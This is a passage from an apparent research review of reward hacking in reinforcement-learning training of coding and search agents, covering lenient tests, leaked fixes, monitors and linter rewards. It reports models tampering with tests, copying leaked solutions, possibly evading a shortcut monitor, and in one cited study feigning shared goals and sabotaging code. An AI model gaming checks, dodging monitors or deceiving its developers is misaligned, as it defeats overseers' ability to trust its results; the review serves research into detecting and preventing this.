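The right-hand column is the safer estimate of wrong behaviour, because a patch can be a valid repair even if it behaves differently from the reference fix on some input the issue doesn't cover. All 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories.

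These percentages show what the tests let through when a model tries to fool them. Agents that try to solve the task produce fewer wrong patches. Another group fine-tuned the repair agent SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 rollouts, which it had kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan examined these rollouts and probed 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes.

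Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches in this last group. It judged 60 wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873, and 91 to differ only harmlessly, such as in ordering or formatting. The other 18 were unclear. A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged 32 more wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these patches, and the two models came from the same family, so they may share mistakes. Under the same procedure, the share of patches judged wrong was 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another public training set. Under a stricter version, it was 2.3% in a third set.

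The harm from a few per cent of wrong patches probably depends on what an agent learns from them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models in an environment where they could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the program that checked the answer. When just 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed manipulation, the models learned it, and it resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. Some of the wrong patches Rajan found are similar, such as those that recognize the tested input and treat it specially. Others are incomplete repairs, which contain no trick that an agent could reuse on the next task.

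### Repairing the tests

Tests that a model writes to tighten a lenient suite contain mistakes too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches and ran each one on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a definite result, the reference fix failed 65 (61.9%). Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. If such a test were added to the reward, no correct fix could pass the suite. Every honest rollout would fail, so the agent would either learn nothing from the task or be rewarded only for getting around the tests.

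Running each new test on the reference fix removes these mistakes, but the test may still accept the wrong patch it was written to block. Rajan asked a model to judge whether the surviving tests rejected the wrong patches. Rajan could check 42 of the approved tests by running them, and 16 of those accepted the wrong patch. In an earlier run without the reference-fix requirement, the judge declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Models can still write good tests under a stricter check, because when Rajan later required every test to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch, the procedure produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

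Liu and colleagues measured how better tests affect training. They started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and kept the 17,861 whose tests distinguished the broken code from the reference fix. An auditing agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task and scored them with the same tests that training would use. On 5,351 tasks, about 30%, a wrong patch written from the issue alone earned full reward.

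The researchers strengthened the tests for these tasks. The reference fix had to pass every addition, and each addition had to follow from the issue or from the project's public behaviour, so that the tests wouldn't require one particular implementation. This worked for 4,909 tasks, and they trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

The untrained model solved 47.4% of 483 SWE-bench Verified problems. After 200 steps of training with the stronger tests, it solved 59.1%. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. During training, however, the model scored higher with the original tests. By step 250, it had reached a perfect score in a group of eight rollouts on 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests. The original tests therefore made training look more successful than it was.

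Each version had only one run, so chance could account for some of the difference. The trainer also retired a task once all eight rollouts had passed its tests, so weak tests both reinforced wrong fixes and removed tasks that the model hadn't learned. This comparison can't separate the two effects, and a trainer that kept every task in use might be harmed less by weak tests. All of the tasks also had tests known to accept a wrong patch. In an ordinary mixture, where roughly 30% of tasks have this problem, stronger tests would probably help less.

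Liu and colleagues also found that a lenient check on individual steps can harm training even when the final tests are sound. Agents request tools, such as running a command, in a fixed format, and the surrounding software often repairs malformed requests. In one version of their training, any invalid request set the reward to zero, but the check ran after the repair, so 6 of 13 kinds of malformed output got through. On a set of 160 tasks, the share of rewarded rollouts rose to about 74.5%, then began to collapse after 42 passes through the data as the model produced badly formatted requests. Checking the raw output instead prevented the collapse. A rollout could contain 100 turns, so the model had many chances to be rewarded for malformed requests that the software had repaired.

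### Agents that find the answer

Better tests don't help when the agent copies the correct fix. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on several kinds of agent tasks, including adding features to existing software. In one early run, 12.33% of the feature-development rollouts used leaked reference code, but these made up 42.84% of the rewarded rollouts, so training reinforced copying.

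Leaks have the most influence on hard tasks, where a copied solution may be the only success in its group and gets as large an advantage as a real solution would. Groups without a real success were probably common in this training, because all eight attempts failed on 82.66% of the feature-development tasks in an initial screening. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they found and protected the test files from changes.

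Liu and colleagues sealed the environment by removing later project history and blocking network access. They compared this with the usual open setting in 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, using the same agent. In the open setting, the agent passed 65.0% of the trials, and an audit found that it had looked up a solution or read the hidden tests in 19 of them. In the sealed setting, it passed 50.0% and the audit found no cheating.

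Developers can't be sure that they have closed every route to a leaked solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes such leaks as a recurring problem in repair training. The developers had a separate agent search the prepared environments for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. A policy that becomes better at searching than that agent could still find others. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested looked for a leaked answer even in an environment that contained none, mostly on hard tasks. Gui suggests that the models learned this in leaky training environments. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't observe their training.

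### The Qwen Team's filter and monitor

The Qwen Team dealt with bad tasks and bad behaviour separately. To find bad tasks, it built an agent that explores each repository and judges whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instructions specify. Several copies of the agent vote on each judgement.

The team compared these judgements with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Given worked examples and the reference fix, the agent scored 91% on judging whether instructions were clear but 81% on judging whether tests matched them. The second judgement is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

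Bad tasks were much more common among the tasks a model never solved than among those it usually solved. A developer who assumes that a task with a zero success rate is merely difficult may therefore keep sampling tasks that no honest agent can pass. A model trained only on tasks that passed the filter did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of the benchmark, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

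Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit from their own audit. A model trained on 7,500 accepted tasks outscored one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks at all five points where they compared the two. That comparison exaggerates the practical benefit of filtering, since an unfiltered collection also contains good tasks.

For bad behaviour, the team first compared how often rollouts passed when they used different shortcuts. It had already removed later project history from the environment and blocked unnecessary network access. Rollouts passed 59.99% of the time overall, compared with 41.47% for those that tampered with the testing program and 72.34% for those that retrieved a solution. These figures don't show how much each behaviour helped, because agents may turn to shortcuts mainly when a task is hard. Retrieval could therefore help more than its 12-point lead over the overall rate suggests,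 and tampering may look unhelpful only because struggling agents try it.

The team then added a monitor to the training of a Qwen-Turbo model. It works as follows:

1. The trainer records each rollout's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request.
3. If a pattern matches, the trainer applies a penalty to the tokens of that rollout.
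4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, looks for new shortcuts, and adds recurring ones to the list.

The monitor counts as an intermediate check because it evaluates the agent's steps, while the tests check the result. The table compares the performance of models trained with and without the monitor. A run that passes the tests is a "clean" success if it doesn't trigger the monitor and a shortcut success if it does. The last column is the sum of the two.

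| Benchmark | Clean successes, without → with | Shortcut successes, without → with | All successes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

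The monitor lowered the model's test pass rate by about 8 points but raised its clean rate by 20. The team's training curves show the same divergence. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the successes relied on shortcuts, and the clean rate fell sharply late in training.

### When the monitor also defines "clean"

The monitor that penalized the model in training also determined which of its successes counted as clean. The fall in shortcut successes from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore shows that the model learned not to trigger the monitor. It may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have switched to ones the monitor didn't recognize. The regular updates make such a switch less likely but can't rule it out, because the reviewing agent may miss the same shortcuts. Rajan cites two other studies in which models learned to evade monitors during reinforcement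 learning.

The monitor can also flag ordinary engineering work, such as looking through a project's past changes. These false alarms mainly affect the results for the model trained without the monitor, which triggered it far more often. Honest successes rose by about 20 points if every flagged success was a real shortcut, but fell by about 8 if none were. The true change is probably much closer to the first figure, since many of the flagged patterns are hard to explain as legitimate work, but its size depends on the monitor's error rate.

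Even a perfect monitor wouldn't show whether a model that copied a fix could have repaired the bug itself. In the open setting, the agent tested by Liu and colleagues passed 39 of 60 trials and cheated in 19. If all 19 were among the passes, it succeeded without cheating in 33% of trials, yet it passed 50% when it couldn't cheat. Part of the Qwen Team's 20-point gain may likewise come from the model using skills it already had once it stopped copying.

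The most useful independent measure for separating these explanations would be both models' pass rates in a sealed environment, where known shortcuts are impossible and every pass counts. If the model trained with the monitor still led by 20 points, it would have become better at repairing software. If its lead shrank to a few points, the monitor would mainly have changed the model's habits, a different but still valuable result. People could also read a random sample of "clean" rollouts to estimate how many shortcuts the monitor missed.

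Neither measure would show whether the patches were correct, because an agent can work honestly and still miss a requirement. Checking correctness requires stronger tests, like those Liu and colleagues built.

### Larger programs leave more untested

A given number of tests covers a smaller share of an agent's code as the code grows. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a complete program would pass both sets.

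Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, and the average gap grew too. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

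One possible reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features need ten separate tests but form 45 pairs, while 100 features form 4,950 pairs. If the number of tests grows only as fast as the number of features, the share of combinations tested keeps shrinking.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That term is too broad for studying what agents learn to exploit, because an agent can build each feature honestly and still fail to make the features work together. The researchers did find deliberate exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Both kinds of failure matter for training, since the visible tests would have rewarded both. But the agents in this study built programs from scratch and did not learn from the results. A repair usually changes a small part of a working program,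 so the same growth rate may not apply.

### When exploiting tests spreads to other behaviour

Some experiments suggest that false positives in training can harm a model's behaviour beyond programming. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on vulnerable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agent tasks.

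Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm came more from how the model interpreted its cheating than from the false rewards themselves.

Researchers later repeated the experiment with four open models and got mixed results. When the prompt described the exploits, all four learned to cheat in most settings, but the increase in wider misbehaviour was often small and varied between runs. When the descriptions came from documents instead, only two of the four learned to cheat. In two models, the documents alone raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not observed. Exposure to descriptions of cheating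 may therefore account for part of the wider misbehaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on documents could provide the same protection as a permissive prompt. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

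All these experiments involve tricks that a model could recognize as cheating. An incomplete repair that happens to pass the tests differs because nothing about it looks like a violation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes this distinction about its own false positives but does not test whether they cause wider misbehaviour. A leaked solution or an altered test is more likely to cause such misbehaviour than a suite that merely misses a requirement.

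### Why exploitation did not grow in the small-model experiment

The use of shortcuts grew during the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, while false positives in Zhang's MBPP experiment stayed at about 15% of accepted programs throughout training. Neither model size nor task length is enough to explain this difference, although Zhang's models had just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote single functions.

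Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, which also ask for short programs. The models were allowed to rewrite the tests but were not told to. They tried it from the start, but their early rewrites contained tests that their own programs failed, and they soon went back to solving problems. After about 25 steps, they found rewrites that accepted any program, and from then on they mostly cheated. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs with different random seeds.

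The most likely explanation is that one trick worked on every problem, as the keywords did in the arithmetic experiments. A model that learns to disable the tests or look up a published answer can do the same on its next task, whereas the mistakes that the MBPP tests accepted had little in common. The models in the MBPP experiments also could not change the tests or search for a solution.

How often a model earns rewards honestly also affects whether it learns to cheat. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer, still learned to cheat. Limiting how many correct programs could contribute to each update made both models cheat sooner. Agents often fail at long repair tasks, which makes a shortcut comparatively more rewarding.

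These differences explain the growth of deliberate shortcuts better than they explain why stronger tests helped in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the weak tests simply missed requirements, as they did on MBPP. The results from that experiment and from MBPP may differ less than they appear to. With the original tests, the repair agent missed out on at least 3.6 of the 11.7 points it could have gained by step 200, or about a third. Zhang's upper bound on the loss was also about a third of what those models gained from training, so the MBPP result does not rule out a loss of the same proportion.

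It also isn't clear that wrong fixes became more common as the repair agent trained. The lower final score could come from a constant rate of false positives, or from the trainer retiring tasks too early. Running the stronger of Liu and colleagues' two sets of tests on every patch that the original set rewarded would show, step by step, whether the share of wrong fixes grew.

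## Linters, type checkers and compilers as rewards

Better tests, like those Liu and colleagues built for software repair, take work to write, and each set covers only one task. Compilers, linters and type checkers apply the same rules to any program, so a trainer can run them after every edit an agent makes, but these tools check much less than a test suite does.

### What the tools can detect

A compiler translates a program into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A linter searches for patterns that often indicate a mistake, such as an undefined name or code that can never run. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds, such as text or a number, and reports operations that don't fit. A language server gives a code editor this kind of information, including where the program defines a function and which other code uses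 it. All four tools can analyze a program without running it, which programmers call static analysis.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a function that converts temperatures between scales but declares the temperature as text. The type checker MyPy reports that the function divides text by a number, subtracts a number from text, and doesn't declare its return type. Declaring the temperature as a number and adding the return type would remove all three warnings. But MyPy would not detect an error in the formula, such as adding 23 instead of 32 to convert to Fahrenheit, because both are numbers.

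The tools also flag harmless code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that static analysis produces many warnings, some of them mistaken. Static analysis researchers call a mistaken warning a false positive, but when the tool is used to check an agent's work, the same warning is a false negative because it rejects correct code.

With a fixed version and fixed settings, a tool gives the same warnings on the same code every time, so its errors are systematic.

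### Deleting the faulty function

Suppose a function that exports a report as a spreadsheet has three warnings and fails its test. In a group of eight rollouts, one repairs the function but leaves one harmless warning. Another deletes the function and the menu entry that calls it, which removes all three warnings but also removes the feature. The other six change nothing.

If the trainer gives a reward of 0.1 for each warning fewer than the original three at the end of the rollout, the repair gets 0.2, the deletion 0.3 and the unchanged programs 0. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from other reward rules.

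| What the trainer pays for | Repair | Deletion | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low warning count at the end | +1.24 | +2.14 | −0.56 |
| The reduction at each edit, added up | +1.24 | +2.14 | −0.56 |
| A low warning count, plus 1 if the tests pass | +2.56 | +0.28 | −0.47 |
| A low warning count, but only if the tests pass | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Adding 0.1 to the reward for each warning that an edit removes, and deducting 0.1 for each one it adds, gives the same totals as a reward based on the final warning count. The two schemes differ only if the trainer credits edits individually, in which case the deletion receives the highest reward of any edit in the group. Without the deduction, an agent could add and remove an unused import 20 times and receive a reward of 2.0.

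Adding a reward for passing the tests makes the repair score well above the deletion, but the deletion still gets a positive advantage. In a group without a successful repair, the deletion would be the only rollout with any reward and would get an advantage of +2.65. Giving the warning reward only when the tests pass avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from such groups. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar rule in Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works.

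The condition works only if someone has written a test for the export. Without one, every program passes, and the deletion again earns more reward than the repair.

### A reward for every use of a tool

In *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, Yifan Zhang (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for changes of this kind throughout a task. Each tool call counts as a step, whether the agent looks up a function, requests the current warnings, previews a rename or applies an edit. After each step, software called Lanser-CLI records the results in a standard format, and the trainer calculates the reward from two consecutive records.

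The calculation uses four measurements. D is the number of errors and warnings in the part of the program under examination. S, from 0 to 1, measures how ready a planned edit is to apply safely. A, also from 0 to 1, is the software's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant. E is 1 if the tool reports a failure, such as an edit that conflicts with other changes, and 0 otherwise. With weights w for each of them,

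Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A

reward for a step = γΦ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E × E

In Zhang's example, γ is 1 and the weights for D, S, A and E are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. When an agent previews renaming a function, the warnings fall from 5 to 2, S rises from 0 to 1, and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The step earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. An edit that changes none of these values but causes a conflict earns −0.5.

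Without the penalty for tool failures, this reward is potential-based shaping if the agent's state includes the measurements. Zhang intends it to be added to the reward for completing the task and acknowledges that the penalty can change which policy is best.

The paper proves that the same request, on the same files and with the same tool and settings, produces the same record if the tool behaves consistently, so anyone can recompute the rewards later. It also proves that with γ = 1, a step never earns a negative reward if no measurement gets worse and no tool fails. This follows directly from the formula and also applies to the deleted export function, where removing three warnings earns 1.5 if nothing else changes. Shaping would cancel this reward only if the trainer set the final potential to zero.

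A practical rule also weakens the cancellation by counting changes in warnings toward the reward only when two consecutive records cover the same part of the program. An agent could examine file B, add three warnings to file A without penalty because the records switch files at that step, and then earn 1.5 by removing them. It could repeat this indefinitely. A trainer can prevent this by measuring the same files throughout, which Zhang's definition allows.

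Zhang presents the software, the propositions and worked calculations but did not train an agent with this reward, so the paper gives no evidence about whether the reward helps an agent learn.

### Removing one of two rewards

Yao and colleagues trained models with static analysis, although only to write single programs. Their method, REAL (NeurIPS 2025), averages the share of unit tests that a program passes with a static analysis reward, which is 1 if the analysis finds no problem and 0 otherwise. A program that can't run gets −1. They used PPO, a two-model method that preceded GRPO.

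The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. There were three sets of problems:

- APPS+ has 2,038 training and 519 test problems in general programming, and MyPy checks the code for problems that would make it hard to maintain.
- SafeSQL has 339 and 85 problems about database queries. A purpose-built analyser looks for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a query.
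- SecCodePLT+ has 655 and 164 problems and covers 17 kinds of security flaw.

The most useful experiments trained the same models with only one of the two rewards. The table shows the percentage of test problems on which the model's program met each standard.

| Problems, model size and standard | Untrained | Tests only | Analysis only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+, 0.5B: passes all tests | 19.7 | 25.1 | 4.4 | 30.6 |
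| APPS+, 0.5B: no warnings | 21.8 | 17.3 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| APPS+, 0.5B: meets both | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| APPS+, 7B: passes all tests | 59.0 | 66.7 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| APPS+, 7B: no warnings | 15.8 | 15.0 | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| APPS+, 7B: meets both | 10.8 | 12.1 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| SafeSQL, 7B: passes all tests | 64.7 | 87.1 | 63.5 | 85.9 |
| SafeSQL, 7B: no warnings | 88.2 | 5.9 | 100 | 100 |
| SafeSQL, 7B: meets both | 58.8 | 3.5 | 63.5 | 85.9 |

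After training on analysis alone, the smallest model wrote almost no working programs, though almost all of its output was free of warnings. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 points on the tests. As in the keyword experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the difference may come from what usually accompanied the rewarded feature. The larger model's clean code may mostly have been ordinary programs with type declarations, while the smallest model's may often have been too simple to do anything.

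Training on tests alone had the opposite weakness. On SafeSQL, it raised the larger model's pass rate by 22 points but cut the share of programs without warnings from 88.2% to 5.9%. The model had learned to write queries that returned the right results but were open to attack. With both rewards, its pass rate was about one point lower than with tests alone, and none of its programs had a warning. Combining the rewards also helped on SecCodePLT+, where the 7-billion-parameter model met both standards on 28.7% of problems with either reward alone and on 61.6% with both.

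These results show that the two rewards cover different faults. They are weaker evidence that the code became safer, because the analyser that supplied the training reward also did the final scoring, as with the Qwen Team's monitor. The same problem affects a comparison in which Yao and colleagues replaced the analyser with security unit tests. On SecCodePLT+, the analyser rated 82.9% of programs clean when the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with the analyser, and 47.0% when it was trained with security tests. The analyser-trained model also passed more of the functional tests (75.6% against 63.4%), which don't depend on the analyser.

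Averaging does not remove the incentive to write clean but useless code. With equal weights, a program that has no warnings and passes no tests earns 0.5, as much as one that passes every test but has a warning. REAL did well despite this, probably because its models often solved the problems. On harder tasks, a clean program that passes no tests could easily earn the highest reward in its group.

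### A linter compared with running the tests

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a linter could replace the tests. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds.

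Each run used GRPO with one of five rewards: whether the answer contained any code, whether the code followed Python's grammar, the code's score from the linter Pylint, its similarity to a known solution, or the share of tests it passed. Pylint scores code from 0 to 10. Ouyang and colleagues divided this score by 10 and used it only if the code followed the grammar. The table shows the published results averaged over five benchmarks, each scored by the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

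| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Contains code | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Grammar | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Pylint | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Tests | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Pylint ranked first as a reward for three of the four models, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that it is a strong alternative to running tests. Using tests also roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, compared with the simplest rewards.

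The accuracy results only weakly support that conclusion, because each setting was run once and most of the differences are small. Seed-Coder scored a tenth of a point higher with Pylint than with tests. Dream-Coder's gain is the largest, but on HumanEval+ it is seven more problems out of 164. Training with tests as the reward also improved the models little and left DiffuCoder worse than before, so Pylint was compared with an unusually weak alternative.

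Pylint has no information about the problem, so it can't reward a model for choosing the right algorithm. It probably helped by reducing careless mistakes, such as undefined names. That benefit should shrink as models improve, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had the highest average before training, showed no benefit.

Of the single rewards, the one for correct grammar lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score the most, from 65.2% to 49.4%. A program can follow the grammar without doing anything useful. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but they did not identify what the model had learned to write. Combining rewards could hurt this model too. Rewarding it both for including code and for passing tests lowered the score to 47.6%. Introducing four rewards one after another, with tests last, gave 64.6%, slightly below the score before this training.

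### One score for code quality

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined the findings of Pylint, MyPy, the security scanner Bandit and several other tools into one score. Each problem adds to a total W according to its severity, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem. The score is 1/(1 + W), so a program with no problems gets 1, a program with a single low-severity problem (which adds 1) gets 0.5, and a program with a single critical problem gets 0.09. The analysis takes well under a second per program.

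The full reward was 0.2 for format, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. These weights can favor the deletion strategy. A correct program with two low-severity problems earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67, while a program that fails every test but has no problems earns 0.70.

They trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems, with and without the quality score.

| Model | Quality, without → with | Tests passed, without → with |
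|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but in their results OLMo passed 29% fewer tests. With only one result per setting, the loss may be partly due to chance, but it fits the pattern in REAL, where only the smallest model lost correctness as its code became cleaner.

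The study's strongest evidence is a blind comparison of solutions from Qwen models trained with and without the quality score. Programmers preferred the solution from the model trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that Qwen had only learned to satisfy the tools. The study did not include such a comparison for OLMo, where it would have been more informative.

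### Recorded exploitation

Two groups found models exploiting these tools during training. In early runs on another dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded the model only for clean analysis results, and it learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no code to flag.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write small web applications with React, a library for building interfaces. When they rewarded it using only the compiler and the linter ESLint, about 74% of its applications compiled, but their visual quality stopped improving. The model had learned to write a minimal skeleton with a header and a few labelled inputs, followed by repeated or placeholder text, which compiled but showed a blank page. Here too, the remedy was to add a check that covered what the compiler and linter missed, in this case a language model that read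 the code and judged whether it did the task. Visual quality then began improving again.

A perfect record can also mean that a check contributes nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) based 40% of the reward for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Bandit's verdict. In the evaluation, Bandit flagged nothing in any program from any version of the model, but the best version passed at least one test on only one of 20 problems. A developer who watched only the security score would have missed this failure. The result isn't evidence of exploitation, because Bandit flagged nothing in the untuned model's programs either.

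Subtler tricks remain mostly hypothetical. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe tricks such as flooding code with comments, manipulating type declarations and adjusting code to pass complexity limits. They instructed a model to produce reward hacks, so their examples show what such tricks could look like but not how often training leads to them.

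### From finished programs to single edits

All the training results above concern models that write one program in one attempt. *BoT-GRPO* comes closest to crediting parts of the work, although its model still writes the whole program before any tool checks it. Its full method penalizes the text on each line that the compiler, ESLint or the language-model judge flags, and applies 75%, 50% and 25% of the penalty to lines one, two and three away. With these penalties, more than 80% of the applications compiled by step 40 of training, whereas ordinary GRPO with the same overall rewards needed about 90 steps to reach that rate. This suggests that the location of a warning is useful, although most settings were run only once.

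The available evidence on agents is about related methods. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent with penalties throughout a rollout for faults such as garbled characters, which is a much simpler check than a linter. *FLARE* (2026) uses a trained model, rather than a compiler or type checker, to look for mistakes in an agent's steps, including syntax and type errors. Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, showed compiler messages to agents that were trying to make programs faster, but did not use the messages as a reward. Precise messages multiplied the success rate by 3.3, but ambiguous ones led agents to make changes that broke the program.

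No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of adding a linter's result on each edit to an agent's training reward. Coverage would probably be lower than in training on single programs, because a linter can check only the steps that change code. If an agent makes 30 edits in 200 steps, the other 170 steps of searching, reading and testing get no score.

A good repair can also cause errors before it is finished. If an agent renames a function that is called in 12 other places and edits the definition first, it creates 12 errors. With the weight in Zhang's example, that edit earns −6, and each of the 12 corrections earns +0.5. The rewards cancel over the rollout, but if the trainer credits each edit only with its own reward, it punishes the edit that began the repair. The agent could learn to avoid changes that affect many files, while deleting a faulty function would still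 earn an immediate reward.

An experiment could separate these effects by training the same agent on the same repair tasks in three ways: with the final tests alone, with the linter's warnings shown as feedback, and with those warnings also affecting the reward for each edit. Hidden tests of the existing features would show whether the agent had improved the code or removed it.

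## Rewards for what a search agent retrieves

Researchers have compared two ways of training search agents with a check that takes little compute and scores what each query returned. They added the score to the reward for the whole rollout in some training runs and credited it to the individual query in others. This comparison is missing for linters.

### How two failed searches can differ

A search agent writes a query, reads the passages that a search engine returns, and then decides whether to search again or answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older systems that retrieve once and answer from the results. A search agent can base later queries on what earlier ones found, which helps with questions that no single passage answers.

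*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent needs three facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. Suppose one rollout finds the first two facts and then guesses the dynasty wrongly, while another finds only passages about unrelated kings. Both get an outcome reward of zero. If every rollout in the group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from the first rollout's partial progress.

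### Three measures of retrieval

The simplest measure is answer match, which is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the text of the correct answer and 0 otherwise. It needs only the answer key, but it gives false positives. If the key lists "Pagan", a passage about pre-Christian religion counts as a match. An agent can also guess an answer, put it in the query and retrieve passages that mention it without supporting it. Answer match gives false negatives too, since the rollout that found the first two facts about Burma scores 0.

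Evidence coverage is the share of the required facts for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages, which someone has to annotate for every question. An agent can reach full coverage without reading what it retrieved, or partial coverage by luck. In one of Huang and colleagues' rollouts, the first query returned a passage identifying Naratheinkha and another giving Narathu's dynasty, but nothing that connected the two men. Coverage was 2/3 even though the agent had no evidence that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

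Coverage can also miss useful evidence, because only the annotated passages count. For a question about where the historian Robert Rosenstone taught, one agent found a passage that named both him and the California Institute of Technology. That passage was enough to answer the question, but the agent's coverage was 1/2 because it had not retrieved a second annotated passage about his career.

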